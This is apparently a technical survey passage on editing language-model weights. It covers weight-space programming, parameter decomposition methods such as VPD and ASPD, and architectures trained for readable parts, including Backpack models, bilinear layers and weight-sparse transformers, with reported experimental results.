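Researchers disagree about how well language models understand the weights they edit. Takehi and colleagues introduced the name "weight-space programming" in November 2026. They had a model edit 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that search, rather than understanding, may have produced such an edit. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) cite a critic's finding that the gain came from stopping the model from looping, not from better mathematics.

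*WeightCode* provides some evidence that Claude's edits didn't come from trial and error alone. When Claude could use the checks but couldn't see the weights or the network's outputs, its net gain on noisy images was 10.8 points instead of 31.8, though this compares only one session of each kind. *WeightBench* (2026), which limits trial and error more strictly, finds that models still can't repair networks precisely enough to avoid serious side effects.

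Researchers agree more about what models produce when they write a whole network. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes these networks as "programs in network form". Goworek and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write a network that plays the video game Breakout, then asked two models to translate its weights back into ordinary code. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

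The approach does much worse when nobody can state the rule. Unlike playing Breakout, telling a handwritten 4 from a 9 can't be reduced to a short list of instructions. The networks Astra wrote to recognize handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and training a network of the same design gave 97%.

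## Splitting trained weights into readable parts and editing them

Before writing its "jump" edit, Claude had to work out which weights in the network handled verbs. Parameter decomposition is meant to provide that kind of information for a whole network in advance. It splits each trained weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and estimates which of them the network needs for a given input. An editor could then look up the subcomponent behind a behaviour and change its output. Researchers have made a few such edits, all in small models and on simple behaviours.

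### From APD to VPD

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Antoine Vigouroux and Lee Sharkey describe three generations of the method. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), from early 2025, splits a network's weights into a sum of components, each spanning all of the weights. Each component takes as much memory as the network itself, so researchers used APD mainly on toy models. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), from later that year, uses rank-one subcomponents of single matrices instead. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced Adversarial Parameter Decomposition in April 2026, abbreviating it VPD because APD was already in use. It was the first version to decompose a whole transformer language model.

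VPD writes each matrix as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where V_c is the direction that subcomponent c reads, U_c is the direction it writes, and Δ is the remainder. A second network then predicts a number g for every subcomponent at every token. A g of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and a g of 0 means that it can do without it. This second network is a transformer that takes in the activations entering all 24 matrices at once. Going by its dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study.

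Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the original model on some text and record its predictions.
2. Let the second network predict g for each subcomponent.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, it can be present, absent or anything in between. The remainder Δ always has a g of 0.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions.
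5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the divergence, with a penalty on high values of g.

SPD chose the values of r at random. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this hid serious flaws, because deliberately chosen removals could make the model's predictions worse than random. VPD therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the values of r that do the most damage.

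VPD also penalizes subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. The penalty on g can't prevent these, because the model needs such a subcomponent whenever either job comes up, and splitting it in two would not lower the total. The extra penalty therefore grows slightly faster than the number of uses. If the model fully needs a subcomponent on s tokens, the extra penalty is proportional to s · log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent needed on 1,000 tokens adds about 9,970 units, while two needed on 500 each add about 8,970 together. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen such mixed subcomponents, which usually did one job when the input pointed along V and another when it pointed the opposite way.

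### Why a lookup table fails the test

A small example shows how VPD's random and adversarial removals rule out a lookup table with one part for each training example.

Suppose a layer passes two-dimensional inputs through unchanged, so that W is the identity matrix. The natural decomposition has one part for each dimension, and most inputs need both. Now take 100 training inputs spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and give each input xᵢ its own part, xᵢxᵢᵀ. Since xᵢxᵢᵀxᵢ = xᵢ, each part reproduces its own input exactly, so every input needs only one part. If the test simply removed the parts an input didn't need, this lookup table would score better than the natural decomposition.

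VPD's test can also keep the unneeded parts, which are supposed to make no difference to the output. But the 100 parts add up to 50 times the identity matrix, so keeping them all makes the output 50 times too large. A remainder of −49 times the identity would cancel the excess, but the test can remove it because it also counts as unneeded. The natural decomposition passes because each of its two parts is unneeded only when the input lies along the other dimension, and the part contributes nothing to the output in that case.

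The test also has to cover partial combinations, because if two parts cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. VPD counts both parts as needed.

This lets someone editing the model combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the model's answer on one text and another set accounts for its answer on a second, the two sets together should still give both answers.

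In practice, VPD seems to avoid lookup tables. Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times its usual number of slots for subcomponents, and it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them by their measure. They also tested transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider layer of sparse features, and found that the number of features used rose almost in proportion to the number available.

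### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their 67-million-parameter, four-layer model into 9,972 live subcomponents. On average, the model needed 205 of them, or about 2%, per token. They did not decompose the matrices at the model's input and output ends.

Without the remainder, all the subcomponents together gave a prediction loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model, so they nearly add up to the network. Keeping only the subcomponents needed for each token raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, levels the original model had reached after only 8% to 12% of its training.

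Many subcomponents have an obvious role. One in the second layer's attention responds to "it", and another to line breaks. To test this more widely, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, then asked it to pick the odd one out. After they filtered out very low values of g, the subcomponents scored about as well as features from standard transcoders. VPD also splits up attention, where many behaviours are spread over several attention heads. For example, a single pair of subcomponents makes several heads attend to recent tokens.

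But one behaviour can involve many subcomponents. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two subcomponents from its MLP layers lowers this to 0.046, and other closing marks become more likely than ">". A search without an adversary found 14 subcomponents that were enough to predict ">", but the prediction failed completely once an adversary could vary the others. For the same prediction after "< u", a search that included the adversary kept 162. Removing two subcomponents is therefore enough to break the behaviour, but copying it into another network would presumably require far more.

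### How much removal the model survives

During training, the adversary gets only three steps of search per batch, though it builds on its earlier results. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues started a new search and gave it more steps. The average KL divergence from the original model was:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

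A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, the natural logarithm of 50,277. After 160 steps, the removals make the predictions much worse than uniform guessing, even though the adversary can only remove what the second network has marked as unneeded.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive every such attack. Under superposition, circuits that an input doesn't use still add a little noise. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, half adding 0.01 to some quantity and half subtracting 0.01, so the noise cancels out. If an adversary removes only the circuits that subtract, a total of 5 remains. An editor would be very unlikely to remove that combination by accident.

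This argument doesn't fully explain the table, though. The noise should differ from one text to the next, and the researchers made the adversary use the same removals for a whole batch of 128 texts so that it couldn't exploit the noise in any one text. A divergence of 40 under that restriction suggests real flaws in the decomposition, and they suspect that a much more robust one is possible. The flaws matter most to someone who wants to explain the whole network by adding up explanations of its parts, since someone making a single edit can measure its effect.

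### Redirecting an emoticon

Bushnaq and colleagues tried one edit by hand. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". A rule that put "o" after every colon wouldn't work, because colons have many other uses. But six subcomponents in the third layer's W_out respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The researchers picked one of the six and gave it a new write direction:

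W′ = W − (U + α · u_o/‖u_o‖) Vᵀ

u_o is the direction in the model's final matrix that raises the score of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting UVᵀ removes the old subcomponent. The other term adds a new one that reads the same direction V but writes towards "o". This term has a minus sign because Vᵀx is negative on emoticons. If Vᵀx is −2 and α is 3, the layer adds 6 units in the direction of "o".

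They compared this edit with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small low-rank matrix and adds it to the existing weights. They trained the LoRAs to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon, with a KL penalty for changing predictions on the 20 tokens on either side. At the same probability of "o", a LoRA trained on ten examples disturbed these nearby tokens less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

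The hand edit did worse than ordinary training, even on an example the researchers said they had "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents seemed to deal only with them. But this was the first editing technique they tried, and LoRA benefited from the decomposition, which was used to identify its training examples as places where the chosen subcomponent mattered. The researchers also measured success only where that subcomponent was active, so it is unclear whether the edit changed emoticons that depend on the other five.

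Rewriting a subcomponent is also riskier than removing it. During training, VPD checks that the model's output stays the same when an unneeded subcomponent is removed. If the subcomponent is unneeded because the input contains nothing along V, changing its write direction does no harm. But if it is unneeded because later layers suppress its output, those layers may not suppress the edited output. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the layer after the edited one caused some of the side effects. They suggest choosing a write direction that doesn't disturb that layer, or training a LoRA constrained to use the subcomponent's read or write direction.

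### Decomposing only the inputs of interest

Fully decomposing a large model would take an enormous amount of computation. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey proposed targeted parameter decomposition, which looks only for the subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs and leaves the rest of the network in Δ.

Running the usual method on the chosen inputs alone gives bad results. The prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", for example, produce activations in only a tiny part of the available space. If w is at right angles to all of these activations, then

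(V + w)ᵀx = Vᵀx

for each activation x that occurs on the two prompts. Training therefore can't distinguish V from V + w. On other text, V + w may respond strongly to things that have nothing to do with numpy, and removing the subcomponent will then disturb the model.

The targeted method avoids this by training on two streams of text. On the chosen inputs, the adversary can remove Δ, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output by themselves. On ordinary text, Δ stays in place, and the penalty on g discourages subcomponents from contributing unless the model uses them.

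Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so Vigouroux and Sharkey checked whether the method gives consistent results. They used the four-layer model from the VPD study and the two import prompts. In one check, they decomposed the model twice from different random starting points. The read directions matched closely between the two runs. The write directions matched slightly less well in attention's query and key matrices, where two directions can rotate together without changing their dot product.

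Full decompositions agree less. The best-matching subcomponents from two VPD runs on the same model had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.51 for read directions, where 1 would mean identical. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism that needs two dimensions, such as the identity layer above, can be split into two rank-one parts in many ways, and only their sum has a meaning. But someone editing single subcomponents could get a noticeably different list from each run.

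The other check used nested targets. Decomposing the numpy and pandas prompts together should yield the subcomponents found for each prompt separately. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 69 strongly matched subcomponents in the separate decompositions. Of these, 18 matched only numpy subcomponents, 19 only pandas ones, and 32 matched both.

However, the same two prompts activate at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. The targeted method can merge subcomponents that are always active together on the chosen inputs, because those inputs provide no way to distinguish them. The method's level of detail depends on which texts the researcher chooses.

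With a broader target, the method can extract a whole skill. Vigouroux and Sharkey took all the CSS code (which sets the layout of web pages) in the training data and found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computing that the full decomposition needed. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English, it tended to predict "the". Many of the 1,638 subcomponents also work on other text, so an editor couldn't remove them all to erase only the model's CSS ability. But some were very specific, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these made CSS predictions worse and left predictions in other languages unchanged.

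### Erasing and swapping two completions

For their editing tests, Vigouroux and Sharkey moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, excluding embeddings. The two import prompts gave 248 subcomponents. When the researchers removed these one at a time, some affected only "np", some only "pd", and others both. Several that affected both also mattered on ordinary text, including some that are active at the start of every line.

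Removing the subcomponents specific to either prompt erased both completions and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence below 0.01. With a decomposition trained only on the two prompts, every removal the researchers tried had heavy side effects.

The next edit left the reading directions alone and exchanged the write directions. Let subcomponent 1 respond to numpy and subcomponent 2 to pandas, and let a₁ and a₂ be their usual activations. The edit replaces

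U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ

with

(a₂/a₁) U₂V₁ᵀ + (a₁/a₂) U₁V₂ᵀ

On "import numpy as", V₁ᵀx equals a₁, so the first term now writes a₂U₂, which is what subcomponent 2 normally writes on the pandas prompt. The researchers did this for two pairs in the same layer, one in the attention value matrix and one in the MLP's W_out. The model then swapped the two completions, even in the middle of real code.

The swap is a stricter test than the erasure. Training directly optimizes subcomponents to be removable without affecting other text, but not to work with a different write direction. A clean erasure therefore mostly confirms that the training worked, while the swap could succeed only if V₁ detects the numpy prompt and U₂ carries the answer "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey picked the two pairs in advance and tried no others, which makes a lucky result less likely. The side effects were somewhat larger than for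 the erasure, but most tokens stayed within a divergence of 0.1, including those where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

These are easy targets because each is a short string that the model has memorized word for word. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect editing knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing the inputs and in designing the edit. They compared the erasure with a cruder decomposition but not with fine-tuning or ROME, so we don't know whether a simpler method would have done as well.

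Redundancy could also undermine this kind of erasure. If a network has two mechanisms for the same task, the penalty on g favours keeping one and leaving the other unnoticed in Δ. Removing the visible mechanism would then leave the knowledge in place. To test this, the researchers removed each subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a stripped-down model with no Δ. If the removal does much more damage in the stripped-down model, Δ probably contains a backup.

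They first tried the test on a toy network that had learned to copy a number in two separate layers. The test showed that the decomposition had missed many of the subcomponents involved. The numpy and pandas decomposition seemed complete, but the CSS one had probably missed some backups. The test works only for a small share of subcomponents. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often retrieve a fact by more than one route, so backups may be a bigger problem for facts than for import statements.

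### Tying subcomponents to activation features

VPD judges a subcomponent by its effect on the model's final predictions. In a deep model, many layers lie between a matrix and those predictions, which makes the signal harder to learn from. In September 2026 Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, proposed a more local method called Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). It trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and uses each of its features as the on-off switch for one subcomponent. With g_c equal to 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, the matrix's reconstructed output is

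ŷ = Σ g_c (V_cᵀx) U_c

Training minimizes ‖Wx − ŷ‖² together with the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Because this loss compares outputs at the matrix, the method works in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. ASPD doesn't require the subcomponents to add up to W or to survive removal in every combination, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects in the researchers' tests. It therefore lacks the safeguard that VPD uses against lookup tables.

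Cao and colleagues tested how local edits to the weights are, using one matrix in each of three models:

1. Train a separate sparse autoencoder on the matrix's output, and choose one of its features as the target.
2. Estimate which subcomponents affect that feature most, and remove the top 1 to 50 of them from the weights.
3. Divide the change in the target feature by the change in the other features.
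4. Compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random subcomponents.

A ratio above 1 means that the chosen removals were more local than random ones:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

When the researchers targeted up to 50 features at once, ASPD's ratio in Qwen rose to 11.1 and VPD's was 0.8.

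The ratios exaggerate ASPD's lead. The raw scores in Qwen, before comparison with random removals, were 0.053 for ASPD, 0.050 for the transcoder and 0.020 for VPD. ASPD and the transcoder were nearly equal, so ASPD's higher ratio comes mostly from the lower score for its random removals.

VPD's results here may be weak evidence of how well its subcomponents can be edited when training succeeds. In the odd-one-out test, where guessing scores 0.20, its subcomponents scored 0.20 in Gemma and 0.22 in Qwen, so they had no recognizable meaning. In the four-layer model, they did about as well as transcoders. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD's learning rates and penalties usually need extensive tuning for each new model. The test does show that VPD is hard to apply to larger models.

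The measure also covers only the features of a single matrix's output, not whether the model's answers change as intended. It applies only to removals, not to rewrites like the numpy swap. Cao and colleagues went a little further in GPT-2 small, where they decomposed all 72 matrices. The model can complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and earlier research had identified attention heads that steer it away from the repeated name. Removing one pair of query and key subcomponents from such a head strongly reduced its attention to that name.

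### Are neurons already readable enough?

All these methods assume that a network's built-in parts, such as its neurons, are poor units for understanding or editing it. Goodfire's Nick Cammarata disputes this for neurons.

An MLP layer already has a rank-one decomposition that needs no training. If vᵢ holds the outgoing weights of neuron i, and eᵢ is the vector that picks out that neuron's activation, then

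W_out = Σ vᵢeᵢᵀ

This sum is exact. If most neurons have one clear role, the sum is also readable, and researchers could skip the work of searching for another split. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces a model's computations directly through its neurons.

Cammarata's case rests partly on a second look at GPT-2 XL. In 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate, made with today's AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Cammarata's 90% figure is for neuron poles, not whole neurons, in Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore cautions against reading the results as a jump from 1.7% to 90%. Even within GPT-2 XL, much of the increase may come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as interpretable.

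Critics object most to the standard. Cammarata argues that neurons pick up related meanings as they learn, a process called recursive generalization. One neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda finds several of the examples still mixed and does not think the work significantly changes the big picture. Cammarata describes the audit of Qwen as preliminary and plans to accompany the essay with a technical paper.

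A neuron with three related meanings may be clear enough for someone who wants to understand a model, but it's a problem for someone who wants to edit it, because changing what the neuron writes for "do it yourself" also changes what it writes for "iy". VPD's penalty on frequently used subcomponents is meant to separate such cases. But several subcomponents can still share one function, as many neurons can, and the model had six subcomponents for emoticons.

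Neurons also exist only in the MLP layers, and one of the two pairs in the numpy swap was in attention. Within the MLP layers, a similar swap might settle the dispute. Researchers could exchange the outgoing weights of a few neurons that each seem to have one clear meaning, then check whether the model's answers change as those meanings predict and otherwise stay the same.

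## Training networks whose parts are readable from the start

VPD and related methods look for readable parts in networks that weren't trained to have them. Other researchers change the architecture or the training so that a network has such parts from the start. Someone editing the network then doesn't have to search for its parts or wonder whether the search found the real ones. But this approach requires training a new model, and researchers have built and edited only small models this way.

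### Backpack models

In an ordinary transformer, what the word "MacBook" contributes to a prediction depends on every layer it passes through and on the words around it. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, separated a word's possible contributions from the context. Their model learns 16 "sense vectors" for each token in its vocabulary, and these stay the same in every text. To predict the word after position i, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

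oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of the word at position j, and α is its weight, which is never negative. A full transformer computes the weights from the text, so the context determines how much each sense counts but can't change the sense itself. Multiplying a sense vector by the model's final matrix shows which words it promotes in any context. For "science", one sense promotes "fiction" and "literacy", and another promotes "replication" and "citation".

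To link the MacBook to HP instead of Apple, the researchers removed the "Apple" component from each sense of "MacBook" and added a matching amount of "HP". The edited model then continued a sentence about the MacBook with "but HP has continued with its Linux-based computing strategy". They published only a few such samples and didn't measure reliability or locality.

They did measure the effect of a second edit, to sense 10, which carried a stereotype about pronouns in words such as "nurse" and "CEO". After prompts such as "My CEO said that", the more likely of "he" and "she" was on average 4.34 times as probable as the other. Setting sense 10 to zero lowered this ratio to 2.88, and reducing it by the best amount for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16. A similar edit to an ordinary transformer's word vectors only lowered its ratio from 7.02 to 6.72.

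The Backpack has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. The readable senses add about 37% to the parameter count. The Backpack predicted web text about as well as a plain transformer with 124 million parameters (perplexity 20.1 against 20.2). It did better on LAMBADA, a test of long-range context (37.5% against 34.9%), but worse on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues don't know whether the design would work in much larger models.

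A sense vector belongs to a token, so an edit to it takes effect wherever that token appears and the sense has weight. If one sense of "Nigeria" promotes "Lagos" both as the capital and as the largest city, an edit will change both answers, as with ROME's key. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, tested for such damage. They gave the model one plain sentence per edit, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". They then trained only the ten or so sense vectors, out of about 800,000, that had much more weight in that sentence than in ordinary text. For capitals, an edit succeeded if the model gave the right city a probability of at least 20% in a longer paragraph. The researchers also limited how far the model's loss on general text could rise. The average gains in success over six tasks, in percentage points, were:

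| Allowed rise in loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense vectors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 0.001% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

Under the strictest limit, most of the gain came from pronoun bias and verb agreement. Success on capitals rose only from 9.9% to 12.5%, or to 18.1% under the loosest limit. Editing sense vectors also did more damage than the other methods where the edit should not apply, such as in a paragraph about a city other than the capital. This damage nearly vanished under the strictest limit.

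The researchers also carried these edits over to GPT-J, which has no sense vectors and is 35 times larger:

log p_new = log p_GPT-J + β(log p_edited − log p_original) + constant

The term in brackets is the change the edit made to the Backpack's predictions, and β scales it. Under the strictest limit, the method improved GPT-J by 4.1 points on average, compared with 1.0 for LoRA applied to GPT-J itself. With a looser limit of 0.01%, LoRA did much better at updating companies' chief executives, with a gain of 16.6 points compared with 1.0 for the Backpack method. Both models must use the same tokens, and the Backpack has to run alongside GPT-J for every prediction.

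### Bilinear layers

Many current language models use gated MLP layers, which compute two linear functions of the input, pass one of them through a nonlinear function σ, and multiply the results entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx)

A bilinear layer leaves out σ. Each neuron's activation is then a product of two weighted sums, (w·x)(v·x), so the layer's output along any chosen direction depends only on products of pairs of inputs:

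output = xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²

The matrix Q lists the strength of every pair and can be computed directly from the weights. Its eigenvectors qᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ split the output into separate terms that add up to exactly that output for every possible input. With an ordinary nonlinear function, researchers usually have to run the network on sample texts and approximate.

Suppose an output should respond only when two features, a and b, are both present. The product ab does this, and it equals

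¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

If only one feature is present, the two squares are equal and cancel. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in a six-layer model trained on simple stories. One output feature promotes positive words such as "good" when a negation such as "not" coincides with features that promote negative words. Its Q had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), and the two corresponding terms alone correlated at 0.66 with the feature's activation. The researchers cherry-picked this circuit, but in the language models they tested, two terms approximated most active features with a correlation above 0.75.

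There is less evidence about editing. In networks that classify handwritten digits, Pearce and colleagues deleted all but a handful of terms per digit, and accuracy fell by about 0.01%. They also used the weights to calculate patterns that, when added to an image, made the network misread it. Both results show that the terms affect the output, but the researchers didn't rewrite any terms to change what a language model knows. The method also needs a meaningful output direction to start from, and in deep models sparse autoencoders supplied those directions. And because the eigenvectors must be at right angles to one another, some may mix several meanings.

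The bilinear model performs only slightly worse than a standard gated one. On the same data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 and the gated model 1.321, and the gated model needed 6% less data to match the bilinear one. With equal training time, the difference almost disappeared. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) objects that deployed models use gated layers, so a bilinear layer requires training from scratch. Pearce and colleagues had already tried converting an existing model, which takes less compute. They gradually removed σ from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama during 400 million tokens of further training. This raised its loss by about 0.05, and the gap was still shrinking at the end. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to attention and reports that transformers made entirely of such layers perform about as well as standard ones.

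### Units that compute "and" and "and not"

Oskin's legible transformer, from July 2026, also multiplies two functions of the input, but first squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1:

A = σ(W_a x), B = σ(W_b x)

where σ is the sigmoid function. Half the units in an MLP layer compute A·B, or "A and B", and the other half compute A·(1 − B), or "A and not B". If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the two results are 0.18 and 0.72. An ordinary matrix, W_o, then determines what each unit writes to the residual stream. The attention value channels, which hold the information that attention moves between positions, have the same form.

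Values near 0 or 1 are easy to read as "absent" or "present", but 0.5 is not. Training therefore adds a penalty of v(1 − v) for every operand v (an operand is one of the A or B values). The penalty is highest at 0.5 and zero at both ends. If an operand has mean μ and variance var over many inputs, then E[v²] = var + μ², so the average penalty is

E[v(1 − v)] = μ − E[v²] = μ(1 − μ) − var

An operand stuck at 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. A detector that outputs 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest has a penalty of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. But an operand that outputs 1 on every input also has a penalty of 0, because μ(1 − μ) and the variance are both zero. This operand is dead, meaning that it carries no information. Training can reach the dead state without finding any pattern worth detecting, and it rarely leaves that state because the sigmoid is almost flat at its ends, so there is hardly any gradient.

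At a fixed mean, the penalty falls as the variance rises, so the formula doesn't support Oskin's description of the penalty as a variance-minimizer. The harm comes from operands whose mean drifts to 0 or 1.

With this penalty, only 2% of the MLP operands were still useful detectors, and perplexity on LAMBADA was 240, compared with 153 when the MLP operands had no penalty. The repair is a variance floor, a second penalty proportional to

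max(0, 1 − var/0.003)

A dead operand gets the full penalty. An operand that outputs 1 on 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.0099 and gets no penalty, so rare detectors are not eliminated. The floor raised the share of useful detectors in the MLP layers to 25% and lowered perplexity to 144.

Oskin then let each unit learn a mix of its logical operation and an ordinary GELU neuron, and gradually increased a penalty on the GELU part. This raised the share of MLP operands that passed the legibility test to 78% in the final model, where 50% of attention value channels also passed. The logical operation made up 81% of the mix on average, but only a fifth of the units were more than 90% logical.

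An operand passes the test if more than half of its values are within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. Training directly optimizes for both, so the 78% partly measures how well that optimization worked. Many operands are barely above the variance threshold, and the share that passes can change by tens of percentage points between checkpoints. Passing also doesn't mean a person can tell what the operand detects.

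The model has 125 million parameters and 12 layers. It matched a GELU transformer of the same size on perplexity and LAMBADA and did slightly better on grammar. Oskin trained each version only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

### How local the edits were

To test editing, Oskin added the output direction of a chosen word to what a single unit writes, so that the model would favour that word whenever the unit was active. The comparison was with neurons in the GELU transformer, which had the same size, training data and optimizer. Oskin adjusted the strength of each edit until all had the same effect where their units were active. The side effect was the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions at positions where the unit was inactive. The side effects in the GELU model were larger by these factors:

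| Layers | GELU side effects relative to the legible model's |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.9 |
| 6–8 | 184 |
| 9–11 | 52 |

The large factors depend on leaving out the positions where the unit is active. Over all positions, the divergence was 0.019 for the legible model and 0.026 for the GELU model, a factor of only 1.4. The test therefore mainly shows that the legible units switch off more completely. If a unit responds to both capital cities and football clubs, and an editor wants to change only the capitals, the damage to football clubs would count as part of the intended effect. Oskin didn't compare the edits with ROME or fine-tuning.

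In a second experiment, Oskin set one unit's A to detect "king" and its B to detect "France", so that A·B was above zero only in texts that mentioned both. An ordinary neuron can also compute "and" for two yes-or-no signals if it activates only when their sum exceeds 1.5, so Oskin overstates the difference in arguing that such a neuron can't do this because it has only one summed input. The legible unit does have an advantage when signals vary in strength, because a very strong "king" signal can't make up for a missing "France".

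The effect of an edit also depends on the vector it adds. Adding the output direction for "France" in a middle layer made the model more likely to output that word, but its predictions were very different from those it makes after a text that mentions France (a KL divergence of 13 to 30). Oskin then used the average difference between the model's internal states with and without France in the text. This reduced the divergence to 0.45, compared with 0.77 with no edit, and made words such as "Paris" and "French" more likely.

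### Shared units or separate ones

Even in the legible model, one concept could involve hundreds of units. Networks tend to share features. For example, a feature for royalty can help predict both "king" and "queen", and it is active whenever either is relevant. Units that share features are therefore often active together. Oskin added a penalty on the correlation between operands and trained the model again at several strengths:

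| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between operands | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Later units that read one concept | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| Items needed to describe a unit's input | 2.2 | 14.9 |
| Operands that pass the legibility test | 79% | 62% |

Without the penalty, changing one concept required editing a median of 562 units, and side effects grew with the strength of the edit. With the strongest penalty, the concept was on a single unit, side effects stayed near a KL divergence of 0.0001, and perplexity barely changed.

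Predictions also became easier to explain. After "The cat is much bigger", the penalized model's prediction of "than" came from about 15 components, including units that respond to words like "longer" and "more". It came from about 31 components without the penalty and 1,200 in the GELU model. Some other predictions, such as the word after "They will never", still came from hundreds of components.

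Shared features may be what lets a model apply something it learned in one setting to another, so a model without them could do worse on unfamiliar combinations even if it predicts ordinary text equally well. Oskin mentions this risk but doesn't measure it.

Sharing features may also make some edits easier. If "king" and "queen" both depend on one royalty feature, an editor can change a rule about royalty for both words in one place. In the separated model, each word has its own copy, so the editor has to find and change every one. This makes the model better suited to correcting single associations than to changing general rules, though nobody has tested it on the benchmarks for either.

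### Networks made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI kept the standard units but removed most of the connections between them. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few incoming and outgoing connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

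The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

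The circuit for closing a string has nine connections and works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it. The model then predicts the matching mark.

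Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. One model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. A long list should dilute that average, and the model did close too few brackets on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

To apply this to an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with linear maps, called bridges, between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar change to a line-ending signal had a weaker effect. Both interventions temporarily changed activations and left the weights unchanged.

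Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that the method guarantees sparse interactions without interference, but at a "terrible cost". He also considers having to train new models a downside.

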